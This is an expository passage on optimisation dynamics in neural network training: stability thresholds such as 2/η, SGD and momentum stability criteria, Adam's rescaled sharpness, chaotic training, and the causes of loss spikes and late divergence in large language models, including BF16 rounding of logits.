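The argument is an exact piece of bookkeeping. Let d be the step taken at one update and r an average of the curvature along that step. The loss then changes by −½‖d‖²(2/η − r), so it falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above. Adding up all the updates gives

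Σ‖d‖²(2/η − r) = 2(L_start − L_end)

The right-hand side is at most twice the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. If the sum of the squared step lengths on the left grows without bound while the loss stays bounded, the average of r, weighted by those squared lengths, must approach 2/η. Litman confirmed this convergence over 4,000 updates at four step sizes. By the mean value theorem, the sharpness at some point along each step is at least r.

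Litman's bound can force the curvature up to the threshold only if the total of the squared step lengths grows without limit. For the loss ½x² with η = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, the curvature is 1 everywhere and the threshold is 20. The squared steps add up to only about 0.053 over the entire run, so the bound shows only that the curvature reaches at least 1. In general, a run that stays well below the threshold has a finite total, so the theorem does not force its curvature upwards. A run that keeps bouncing across a valley has a total that grows without limit, but it is already at the threshold.

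The result explains why persistent large steps and a bounded loss require an average curvature of 2/η, but not why a network's sharpness rises far enough for the oscillations to begin. Damian and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues, and Regis and Chewi in their first Rod Flow paper all describe this rise, called progressive sharpening, as unexplained. The accounts for small or linear networks in the previous section are still the best partial answers. Litman notes that the theorem does not predict how long a run stays near the threshold or how fast its loss falls there, and that it excludes networks with ReLU neurons unless the activation's corner is smoothed.

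A related result shows how to detect the regime without computing the Hessian. If the parameters almost return to the same place after two updates, the curvature along the step must be close to 2/η. For example, when the net distance moved over two updates is 1% of the length of one step, the curvature is within 0.5% of 2/η.

### Losses on which training still diverges

Self-stabilisation requires the sharpness to fall, so it cannot occur on a quadratic loss, where ∇S is zero and the sharpness is constant. A run can also diverge if it starts too far above the threshold, as in the catapult model. In the quartic example, any run that starts more than √21 ≈ 4.6 from the centre diverges.

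Berthier found that training can also fail when the oscillation starts out too small. His example has a slight slope across the valley, which keeps x from vanishing while the curvature is still low. When he removed this slope, x became exponentially small, the sharpness rose far above the threshold, and the eventual correction was so large that the run diverged. The loss ½sx² − s behaves the same way. If x starts at 10⁻²⁰ instead of 0.5, the curvature rises to 31 before the oscillation is large enough to stop it. Five updates later the curvature is −42, and after three more x is above 60,000. Berthier conjectures that the central flow is valid only if something keeps disturbing x, such as a slope, noise or rounding error. His derivation also has to assume that the path stays within the stable region, but in this example it does not.

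Real training has plenty of disturbance, so this failure may be rare. However, these flows do not describe the noise in minibatch training, because they all assume that every update uses the same loss. Cohen and colleagues leave a central flow for minibatch training as an open problem, and Damian and colleagues note that even the right definition of stability is unclear in that setting.

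## How noise, adaptive optimisers and many dimensions move the limit

Most practical training breaks two assumptions behind the classical limit of 2/η. The first is that every update uses the same loss, but each minibatch has its own loss and curvature. The second is that the optimiser subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient, but Adam and similar methods rescale the gradient first. Randomness also makes "stable" ambiguous, because the average over many runs can diverge while a typical run converges.

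### One example with different limits

Suppose that half of the training examples have the loss ½x² and the other half 1.5x². They share a minimum at x = 0, but their curvatures are 1 and 3. If each update draws one example at random, then

x ← (1 − ηh)x, where h is 1 or 3 with equal chance

The full loss has curvature 2, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for η below 1.

The average of x over many runs has the same limit, because its multiplier is 1 − 2η. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023) prove more generally, in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, that near a minimum the mean of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the minibatch version) follows full-batch gradient descent. Stability of the mean is a weak guarantee, because runs on opposite sides of the minimum cancel and the mean can be near zero when no single run is.

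Squared distances cannot cancel. Each update multiplies the expected squared distance by

½(1 − η)² + ½(1 − 3η)² = 1 − 4η + 5η²

which is below 1 only when η is below 0.8. This criterion is mean-square stability. It belongs to a family that Ma and Ying (2021) define in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, where stability of order k means that the k-th moments of the displacement stay bounded. Order 1 is stability of the mean, and order 2 is mean-square stability. Higher even orders give more weight to rare, large excursions and are stricter. At order 4 the limit in this example is about 0.73, and it approaches 2/3 as the order rises. Below 2/3, even an unbroken series of draws with curvature 3 would converge.

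A typical run has a different limit. Over a long run the two curvatures come up about equally often, so each pair of updates multiplies the distance by roughly |(1 − η)(1 − 3η)|, which is below 1 for any η under 4/3. The average logarithm of the multiplier is called the Lyapunov exponent, and if it is negative, x goes to zero with probability 1. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, call this almost-sure stability. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) had already related a similar notion, stability in probability, to the sign of the same exponent.

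| Step size η | Multipliers for h = 1 and h = 3 | Mean of x, per update | Expected squared distance, per update | Typical distance, per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 and −1.1 | × −0.4 | × 0.65 | × 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and −1.7 | × −0.8 | × 1.45 | × 0.41 |
| 1.05 | −0.05 and −2.15 | × −1.1 | × 2.31 | × 0.33 |
| 1.4 | −0.4 and −3.2 | × −1.8 | × 5.2 | × 1.13 |

At η = 1.05, an update that draws curvature 1 lands almost on the minimum, and one that draws curvature 3 overshoots badly. After ten updates, a run with five draws of each is at about 0.000014 of its starting distance from the minimum, but the average distance over all runs is 2.6 times the starting distance. Most of that average comes from the one run in 1,024 that draws curvature 3 all ten times and ends up 2,100 times as far away as it started.

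Chemnitz and Engel show that the exponent matters for real losses as well as linear approximations. If the exponent is negative at a minimum, SGD has a nonzero probability of converging arbitrarily close to that minimum. If the exponent is positive, the probability is zero. Their proof covers regression with one output and batches of one example, for networks with enough parameters to fit the data exactly. It does not cover classification with cross-entropy, where no finite weights bring the loss to zero.

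In the example at η = 1.05, about 1.2% of runs reach 100 times their starting distance before they converge. On a quadratic loss these runs always come back, but on a real loss they may by then have left the region where the quadratic approximation holds. This may be why almost-sure stability looks too permissive in practice. Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that stability in probability would let SGD converge far beyond the limit for gradient descent, but extensive experiments have not shown this.

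### Batch size and the mean-square limit

For one parameter and a minimum that all the examples share, the mean-square limit is

η < 2/(a + pσ²/a)

Here a is the average curvature, σ² is the variance of the curvature between examples, and p is about 1/B for batches of B examples from a large dataset. With a = 2 and σ² = 1, the limit is 0.8 for single examples, 0.94 for batches of 4 and 0.99 for batches of 32.

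Mulayoff and Michaeli derived the exact condition for any number of parameters. They also found that a simpler process, which takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-batch step otherwise, has the same limit. Smaller batches can therefore only lower the limit, and moderate batch sizes bring it close to the classical value unless the examples differ greatly in curvature.

They tested this on small networks that classified handwritten digits. They started the networks with large weights, which made nearby minima unstable, and raised the step size gradually to make each run settle as close to its limit as possible. The final sharpness was almost exactly 2/η with batches of 32 or more, but much lower with batches of one or two. The full mean-square condition involves a matrix too large to compute for these networks, but a lower bound on it coincided with 2/η over a wide range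 of step sizes, as the theory predicts for runs at the edge.

The gap can be much larger with many parameters. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that a minimum can be linearly stable for SGD only if the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues, is at most 2/η. Gradient descent requires this only of the largest eigenvalue. Suppose the training examples are spread evenly across 100 parameters, and each example affects just one parameter, with curvature 100. The full loss has curvature 1 in every direction, so gradient descent is stable up to a step size of 2. But an SGD update on one example multiplies that parameter's distance from the minimum by 1 − 100η, so SGD is stable only up to 0.02, which is 2 divided by the trace.

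All of these limits apply to directions with curvature. If the examples do not share a minimum, their gradients cancel only on average, and any component along a flat direction makes the parameters drift randomly. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the expected squared distance along such directions then grows without bound at every step size. They note that this movement may change the trained model although it does not raise the loss. The parameter y in the first section drifts in this way. Along the curved directions, the parameters fluctuate around the minimum at a distance that shrinks with η, so lowering the step size late in training reduces the loss.

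### The edge of stochastic stability

These results apply near a minimum, but most of training takes place elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that an SGD update sometimes raised the training loss in expectation and sometimes lowered it, whereas a smaller step or a larger batch at the same point would have lowered it consistently. This suggested that SGD also trains at some kind of edge. Full-batch sharpness does not define this edge, because it stayed below 2/η.

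In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that batch sharpness does reach 2/η. For a batch with gradient g and Hessian H, gᵀHg is the curvature of the batch's loss along its gradient, multiplied by the gradient's squared length, ‖g‖². Batch sharpness is the average of gᵀHg over batches, divided by the average of ‖g‖². When it is below 2/η, updates on average lower the loss on the batch that produced them, to leading order in η.

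In the example with curvatures 1 and 3, batch sharpness is (1³ + 3³)/(1² + 3²) = 2.8, which equals 2/η at η = 0.71. The mean-square limit is close to this, at η = 0.8. The difference is consistent with the theorem by Andreyev and Beneventano, which guarantees instability only when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a margin proportional to η.

Batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there at every batch size in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a residual network trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at about the same time but at a lower level, and this level was lower for smaller batches.

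A plateau alone is weak evidence that curvature limits the run, because noise can also produce one. SGD with a fixed step size jitters around a minimum however flat it is, and some ratios of noise to gradient settle at 2/η regardless of curvature. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguished the two cases by changing the settings during a run. A larger step somewhat widens an oscillation that comes only from noise, but if curvature limits the run, it makes the loss spike and sends the parameters to a flatter region.

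They saw such spikes when they raised the step size or reduced the batch size, but only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. The change in batch size is the more telling test because it doesn't alter the full loss or its sharpness. That sharpness was below 2/η both before and after the change, so it could not have caused the spike. Lowering the step size or enlarging the batch made batch sharpness climb again. Spikes also occurred without any change in settings, when several unusually sharp batches came up in a row.

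These experiments covered only image classification, mostly with fixed step sizes. The theorem also does not explain why training brings batch sharpness to 2/η, or predict where full-batch sharpness will settle.

### A formula for the sharpness gap

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived such a prediction by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations from the previous section. As before, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction, y the excess sharpness, α the strength of progressive sharpening and β the squared length of the sharpness gradient. The equations become

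x ← −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

where ζ is the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, with mean zero and variance σ².

For sharpness to stay level on average, the second equation requires the mean of x² to be 2α/β, exactly as without noise. But the noise now adds η²σ² to the mean of x² at every update. To keep x² at the required size, the first factor has to shrink it by the same amount, so y must be negative. If y and x² are roughly uncorrelated, balancing the two gives

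average y ≈ −ηβσ²/(4α)

Noise thus supplies part of the oscillation that holds the sharpness down, so the sharpness settles below the threshold. In the loss ½sx² − s with η = 0.1, where α = β = 1 and the threshold is 20, noise with a variance of 40 would lower the average curvature to about 19. The noise variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so the gap between the sharpness and the threshold should be too.

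Liao and colleagues tested the formula mainly on a fully connected network with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a threshold of 200. Sharpness settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. On a convolutional network, batches of 50 lowered it from 202 to 131. The gap on the fully connected network fell as the batch size to the power −1.27, against a predicted −1. The noise variance fell at a similar rate, with a power of −1.21, which supports the proposed cause. The predicted size of the gap remains untested because it depends on α, which is hard to measure accurately, so the researchers compared the formula with the results using a scale fitted at one batch size.

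The formula is also hard to reconcile with two of the earlier findings. Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law relating batch size to the gap between 2/η and the sharpness. When they added artificial noise to full-batch gradients, full-batch sharpness still rose to 2/η, even when the noise had the same covariance as minibatch noise. Under the formula, such noise should have lowered the sharpness. The formula may apply only when the gap is small, because its proof assumes limited noise. With very small batches, differences in curvature between batches may matter more than noise in the gradient.

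### Momentum raises one limit and lowers another

For full-batch training, the momentum threshold given in the first section follows from a short calculation. Heavy-ball momentum, the standard kind, keeps a running sum v ← βv + g and moves the parameters by −ηv, where β is now the momentum coefficient. Along a direction with curvature λ, eliminating v gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)xₜ − βxₜ₋₁

Solutions have the form rᵗ, where r² − (1 + β − ηλ)r + β = 0. The two roots multiply to β, so when they are complex they have size √β and the error shrinks. Instability begins when a real root reaches −1. Substituting r = −1 gives ηλ = 2 + 2β, so the threshold for λ is (2 + 2β)/η. At β = 0.9 this is almost twice the value without momentum. Momentum raises the threshold because a gradient that changes sign at every update partly cancels in the running sum.

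Minibatch noise does not cancel in this way, and momentum accumulates it over about 1/(1 − β) updates. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, give the mean-square limit for one parameter:

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β))

where a and σ² are again the mean and variance of the curvature. The first term comes from the average curvature, and momentum reduces it. The second comes from the noise, and momentum increases it. For curvatures of 1 and 3, raising β from 0 to 0.9 lifts the full-batch limit from 1 to 1.9 but cuts the single-example limit from 0.8 to 0.33.

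Their networks showed the same reversal. In training on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness settled near 2(1 − β)/η with batches of at most 16 and approached 2(1 + β)/η with large batches. At β = 0.9, the second level is 19 times the first. Much ordinary training on CIFAR-10 uses batch sizes in between, where neither formula is accurate. In one run with batches of 16, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 caused a loss spike.

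When noise dominates, momentum has about the same limit as plain SGD with a step size of η/(1 − β). Full-batch sharpness settled at similar levels with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 as with η = 0.01 and no momentum, although the two runs took different paths. Raising β in small-batch training therefore calls for a lower η to match. For momentum, however, nobody has proved that batch sharpness above these levels causes instability, and Andreyev and colleagues tested only small image networks.

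### Adam and RMSProp

Adam combines momentum with a separate scale for each parameter. It keeps a running average of the gradient, m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, and divides each coordinate of m by the recent root-mean-square size of that coordinate's gradient. If these divisors change slowly, they act as a fixed change of units. Stability then depends on the rescaled Hessian, which for a single parameter is the curvature divided by the recent gradient size.

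The rest is heavy-ball momentum with one difference. Adam's average is 1 − β₁ times the running sum, so (1 − β₁)η takes the place of η in the threshold:

(2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

At the usual β₁ of 0.9 this is 3.8/(0.1η), or 38/η. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian typically rose to this value in full-batch training and stayed there. Minibatch training behaved similarly, especially with large batches.

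With η = 0.001, the threshold is 38,000. A parameter with curvature 100 and gradients of about 0.01 has a rescaled curvature of 10,000, which is stable. If its gradients shrink to 0.001 while the curvature stays the same, the rescaled curvature rises to 100,000 and the parameter begins to oscillate. Shrinking gradients can therefore make Adam unstable, which contributes to some failures of large runs. The oscillation then enlarges the gradients, which raises the divisor and lowers the rescaled curvature again.

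Adam can regain stability by changing its divisors instead of moving to a flatter region, an option plain gradient descent lacks. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that adaptive optimisers could keep advancing into regions of high curvature that gradient descent at the edge of stability could not enter. A rescaled sharpness of 38/η therefore does not set a fixed limit on the ordinary sharpness.

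A simplified version of RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, uses one divisor √ν for all parameters, where ν is a running average of the squared gradient length. Its effective step size is η/√ν. At the edge of stability this equals 2/S, where S is the sharpness, so the optimiser takes the largest steps that the local curvature allows. On the loss ½Sx², it ends up jumping between η/2 and −η/2. The gradient at these points has size Sη/2, so √ν settles at the same value and each step has length η, regardless of the curvature.

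The central flow then contains the same term as for gradient descent, ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the variance of the jumps. Here σ² is about η²/4 when the oscillation supplies most of the gradient, so the term is about (η²/8)∇S and pulls steadily towards lower sharpness. Raising η strengthens this pull but does not lengthen the effective step at a given sharpness, because ν rises with η.

Lower sharpness in turn permits longer steps. If S falls from 100 to 50, the effective step size doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. In their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues called this "acceleration via regularization" and considered it key to how well adaptive optimisers work. These optimisers can still enter sharp regions, because the pull towards lower sharpness competes with progressive sharpening and may be weaker. The central flows analysis covers full-batch training, and there is no comparable account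 yet of Adam with small batches.

### Several unstable directions at once

With many parameters, the largest eigenvalue also becomes a less reliable sign of instability. In Farid's small transformer, several eigenvalues exceeded 2/η, but the curvature along the optimiser's step equalled 2/η.

The curvature along a step is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the squared step length lies along each eigenvector. If five sixths of the squared length lies along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 10% above the threshold of 2/η, and the rest lies along one whose eigenvalue is half the threshold, the average is exactly 2/η. By Litman's identity from the previous section, such a step leaves the loss unchanged, even though one eigenvalue is above the threshold.

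Measuring the eigenvalues is also harder in this regime. Farid found that the largest eigenvalues were clustered together and changed order at every update. Repeated multiplication by the Hessian, the method LeCun and colleagues used, can then underestimate the sharpness because the result mixes several directions instead of converging on the sharpest one.

Several unstable directions also make the motion less regular, as Berthier's analysis predicts. In Farid's experiments, gradient descent on the transformer went from a simple oscillation between two points to irregular motion as the step size grew.

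### Chaos and the fractal boundary

Irregular motion is chaotic if tiny differences between two runs grow exponentially while both runs stay bounded. Hofmann's loss ¼(x² − 1)² gives an exact example at η = 2, twice the threshold for its minima. The update is then x ← 3x − 2x³. Writing x as √2 cos φ turns it into

√2 cos φ ← −√2 cos 3φ

so each update triples the angle φ, apart from the change of sign. From any start between −√2 and √2, x stays in that range forever and the loss never exceeds 0.25. But two runs whose angles differ by one part in a hundred million have nothing in common after about 17 updates, because 3¹⁷ is about 129 million.

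The Lyapunov exponent also measures this growth, but between two nearby runs rather than between a run and a minimum. A positive exponent means that small differences grow, and in this example it is log 3. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) estimated such exponents for a neural network. The loss fell steadily at a step size of 0.01, but at a step size of 1, in the edge-of-stability regime, there was evidence that small differences in the starting weights grew.

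In a chaotic run, a rounding error can change the final weights even when the data, their order and all the settings are the same. The overall course may still be predictable, as it was when the central flow tracked the training of a Vision Transformer. But two runs with similar loss curves may have reached different solutions.

A small change in the settings can decide whether a training run works at all. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained small networks with separate step sizes for their two layers and mapped which pairs of step sizes led to convergence and which to divergence. In every configuration he tested, the boundary between the two showed new detail at every magnification, over more than ten orders of magnitude.

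Fractals such as the Mandelbrot set arise in a similar way. They mark the settings for which a repeatedly applied function stays bounded, and training also applies one function repeatedly. Near the boundary between convergence and divergence, a run can diverge at one step size and succeed at a slightly larger one, so a single successful run there is poor evidence that neighbouring settings are safe. Further inside the region where training converges, small changes in the step size do not cause divergence.

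## Loss spikes and late divergence in large language models

Google's PaLM (2022), a 540-billion-parameter language model, had about 20 loss spikes during training. A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss, which may or may not recover. The engineers responded to each spike by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, from about 100 updates earlier and skipping the batch of data that had triggered it (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026, *COPUS*). This kept the run going but did not explain the spikes. When PaLM's developers replayed the same batches from other checkpoints, the spikes did not recur (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*).

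A run of that size can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, so researchers look for the same failures in smaller models. In *Small-Scale Proxies for Large-Scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) reproduced them by training small models at unusually large step sizes, and several groups have since copied the approach. This makes controlled experiments practical, but a small model at a large step size may not fail for the same reason as a large model at a normal one.

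### Adam's divisors and the stability threshold

The theory in the earlier sections suggests that spikes occur when curvature crosses the stability threshold. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that Adam produces spikes even when the curvature never changes. On the loss ½θ², Adam reduced the loss steadily for a while and then made it jump, even at step sizes far below gradient descent's limit of 2. Spikes are therefore not fully explained by the idea that training becomes unstable as it reaches regions of lower loss because those regions are sharper.

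The jump comes from Adam's divisor √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient g²:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

As the gradient shrinks near the minimum, so does v, and the effective step size η/√v grows. By Adam's threshold from the previous section, training at a curvature of 1 becomes unstable when this ratio exceeds 38. Bai and colleagues found that the ratio reached about 38 just before the loss began to spike, whatever the value of η.

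Crossing the threshold does not usually cause a spike, because the resulting oscillations raise v in time to restore stability. A spike occurs if v rises too late. v keeps falling as long as g² is below it, even if the gradients are already growing. If they have shrunk to a hundredth of √v, they must grow a hundredfold before v stops falling. After that, v still rises slowly. To double v in one update, a gradient must be about 32 times √v with β₂ = 0.999, or 4.6 times √v with β₂ = 0.95.

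Bai and colleagues call this failure to keep up "decoupling" and report it in networks up to large transformers. They predicted spikes better from the curvature along the gradient than from the largest eigenvalue, which fits Farid's observation that a transformer can have several eigenvalues above the threshold without diverging. They found that lowering β₂ reduced the spikes, and *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) also identifies β₂ as the cause of the spikes in its case study.

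A deliberate change in the settings can cause the same lag. Sakip and colleagues trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters while repeatedly enlarging the batch, at most doubling it each time. They raised the step size η with the square root of the batch size, so a doubled batch meant a 41% larger step. Spikes were most visible when the batch size changed. A 41% larger η lowers Adam's threshold by 29% at once, while v still reflects the earlier gradients. A network that was just below the old threshold is then unstable until growing oscillations raise v. With their β₂ of 0.95, v averages over roughly 20 updates, which is consistent with all their spikes recovering within a few updates. But Sakip and colleagues took the explanation from Bai and colleagues and did not test it by measuring curvature.

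Warmup and gradient clipping are the standard precautions. Warmup raises the step size gradually from near zero, so the threshold falls slowly enough for the curvature and Adam's averages to adjust. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives typical settings, with warmup over the first 3,000 to 4,500 updates and a clipping limit of 1. In the largest model, clipping affected 1.5% of updates in the first phase of training and 0.5% in the second.

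Clipping can limit the influence of one extreme batch, but it does little to limit the step Adam takes on a parameter whose gradients have been near zero for a long time. If that parameter then receives a gradient g, Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 moves it by about η × 0.1g/√(0.001g²), or 3.2η, where η is the learning rate. Because g cancels, clipping the gradient doesn't make the step smaller. With β₂ = 0.95, the step is only 0.45η. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Molybog and colleagues that observed this pattern in the early layers of language models. Gradients and their running averages decayed to almost zero there before a large gradient set off a spike.

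### Attention scores, output logits and expert routing

Other explanations concern particular parts of the network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers pass information between tokens. For each pair of tokens, an attention layer computes a score by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get weights that sum to 1. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but scores of 20 and 0 give weights of almost exactly 1 and 0.

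Attention scores are products of queries and keys, which both come from learned matrices, so the scores can grow quickly when both matrices grow. Large scores make attention very sensitive to changes in the parameters. Raising a score of 2 by 5% increases that token's weight relative to the others by about 11%, while raising a score of 100 by 5% multiplies that relative weight by about 150.

Query-key normalisation prevents this by rescaling every query and key to a standard length before multiplying them. If each vector has 128 entries with a root-mean-square size of 1, and the layer divides the product by √128 as usual, no score can exceed about 11.3 unless the network also learns a scaling factor. Wortsman and colleagues recommended it, and Chen and colleagues used it in all their runs to rule out attention scores as a cause of spikes.

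The final layer has a similar weakness. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In one loss spike in a 162-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found a text in which "ery" should have followed "Command" to make "Commandery". The model gave the fragment "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on this prediction was 610, compared with an average of under 4 for such models. When they replaced "Command" with a comma, the largest logit dropped to 95 and the loss to 12.7.

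PaLM's developers introduced z-loss to keep logits from growing. It adds λ(log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated logits and λ is typically 0.0001. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but shifts log Z by that constant, so the penalty discourages such shifts. With λ = 0.0001, the penalty adds 1 to the loss when log Z is 100.

Mixture-of-experts layers are an additional source of instability in many of the largest models. Each of these layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 6 of the 384 routed experts in each layer for a given token, so only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model's loss spikes consistently occurred alongside abnormally large values, or outliers, in these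 layers, and that routing appeared to make the outliers worse. This may be because each update changes both the features and the choice of experts, and each change can amplify the other.

Simple rollbacks restored the run for a while, but the spikes came back. The developers then separated the two changes with what they call anticipatory routing. The network computes its features with the current parameters but chooses experts with parameters from some updates earlier. The target network in value learning similarly weakens a feedback loop by using an older copy of the weights. Anticipatory routing adds about 20% to training time while it is active. The system turns it on only after detecting a spike and making a short rollback, and later returns to ordinary training, so the total added time was negligible.

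As a second remedy, the developers clamped the two signals that the expert networks multiply together, limiting one to between −10 and 10 and capping the other at 10. They report that this eliminated the outliers without harming performance. However, *DeepSeek-V4* gives no spike counts or comparison runs for either method, and the developers write that a comprehensive theoretical understanding of why the methods work "remains an open question".

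### How rounding error can end a run

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues traced a slower failure, which they call a time-bomb spike, to rounding in the final layer. A run can seem normal for most of its training, then stop improving and get steadily worse without recovering. The failure begins with a drift in the logits that would be harmless if computers stored numbers exactly.

Let h be the vector that enters the final layer and E the layer's weight matrix, with one row per token in the vocabulary. The logits are z = Eh. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, the gradient for row i is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h. Both the pᵢ and the yᵢ sum to 1, so the gradients of all the rows sum to zero. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore never changes the average row.

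Adam breaks this balance because it divides each row's gradient by that gradient's recent size. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. With h = 1, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to zero. Rare tokens usually have smaller gradients and so smaller divisors. If the divisors are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, the rescaled gradients are −1, 2 and 2, which sum to 3. An update then lowers the average logit by η, and these changes can accumulate over many updates.

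In exact arithmetic this drift has no effect on training. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities and gradients stay the same. But language models usually compute their logits in BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, but between 1,024 and 2,048 they are 8 apart. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024, which BF16 rounds to the same number, and the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5. Standard softmax code subtracts the largest logit first to avoid numerical problems, but this happens after the rounding, so it can't restore the difference.

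Chen and colleagues tested this by changing only the precision of the final layer. They trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times what a common rule recommends for that size. One setting used the 32-bit format FP32 throughout the layer. "BF16 mixed", the usual choice in large-scale training, stores the weights in FP32 but multiplies them in BF16. "BF16 true" also stores the layer's weights and Adam's averages in BF16. The table shows how many of five runs failed, and a dash means no result was reported.

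| Precision of the final layer | η = 0.001 | η = 0.003 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.03 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| BF16 mixed | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| BF16 true | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, which stayed stable, so growth alone did not cause the failures. To measure the rounding error, Chen and colleagues recomputed the logits in FP32 from the same h and compared them with the BF16 values. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

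Longer training made the problem worse. Runs of the 28-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens ended before the problem appeared. In a larger experiment, models with 404 million parameters trained on 96 billion tokens, 12 times the recommended amount. Two of the runs had almost the same loss for most of training, until the one with the larger step size began to deteriorate.

#### Four ways to prevent it

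Computing the final layer in FP32 is the most direct fix, but it is slow and doubles the memory for the logits, which are often the largest set of values in memory during training. The other three methods keep BF16 mixed precision and stop or limit the drift. The first trains the final layer using gradient descent with momentum, which keeps the row gradients in balance, and uses Adam for the rest of the network. The second, μ-centering, subtracts the average row from every row after each update. The third is z-loss. At a step size of 0.1, each of the three prevented failure in all five runs of the 28-million-parameter model and kept the rounding error small.

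In a separate test of these methods on models with 162 and 404 million parameters, only momentum gradient descent was stable for both models at every step size from 0.1 to 0.3. It needed a high momentum coefficient of 0.99 to learn quickly enough. In the BF16 true setting, it also ended with a noticeably higher loss than z-loss or μ-centering, apparently because it learned more slowly.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to bigger models because their step sizes were large. The step-size rule in *K2-Horizon*, extrapolated down to 28 million parameters, gives a step size of very roughly 0.005. BF16 mixed runs failed only at 0.03 and above, several times that value, but BF16 true runs already failed at 0.003. The evidence is therefore strong that rounding can cause late divergence, but how often it does so in the largest runs is still unclear.

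#### Other effects of low precision

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching*, found a related effect in "Slingshot" spikes. These recur in small networks trained long after they fit their data perfectly, even though curvature should vanish at this stage of cross-entropy training and leave the network stable. Once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 16, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its gradient to exactly zero, while the wrong logits keep their tiny gradients. The gradients across the logits then no longer sum to zero, so the average row of the output layer's weights drifts, and the features feeding that layer drift with it at an accelerating rate. The drift eventually narrows the gap between logits for some examples, and the correct logit's gradient returns. By then, the values Adam divides its updates by are tiny, and in one experiment the updates became about 40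 times larger than before. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed these spikes.

The same remedy made the problem worse in a language model with 110 million parameters. After 100,000 updates, the average logit was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit loss. Liu and colleagues attribute the growth to the very uneven frequencies of words, which can push the average row in one direction even without rounding. Chen and colleagues tested another correction to the loss calculation, which delayed the failure in the BF16 true setting but did not prevent it in any of the five runs. A more accurate loss cannot recover differences between logits that the previous calculation has rounded away.

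### Why curvature measurements miss rounding failures

Chen and colleagues' proof implies that measuring curvature would give no warning of the drift, although they do not discuss curvature. Adding any vector to every row of E leaves the loss unchanged for every input and every setting of the other parameters, so all derivatives of the loss are unchanged too. The gradients and the Hessian are therefore the same whether the average logit is 0 or −1,000. With the same gradients, Adam's divisors and the rescaled curvature do not change either. Every test based on 2/η or Adam's threshold gives the same result at the start and end of the drift.

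In linear stability analysis, the drift is movement along a flat direction, where the multiplier is 1. The run fails because the computer does not evaluate the exact loss that the analysis describes. Rohrs's controller failed in a similar way, when its gain drifted through values that were safe in the designer's model and reached a region where the dynamics omitted from that model mattered.

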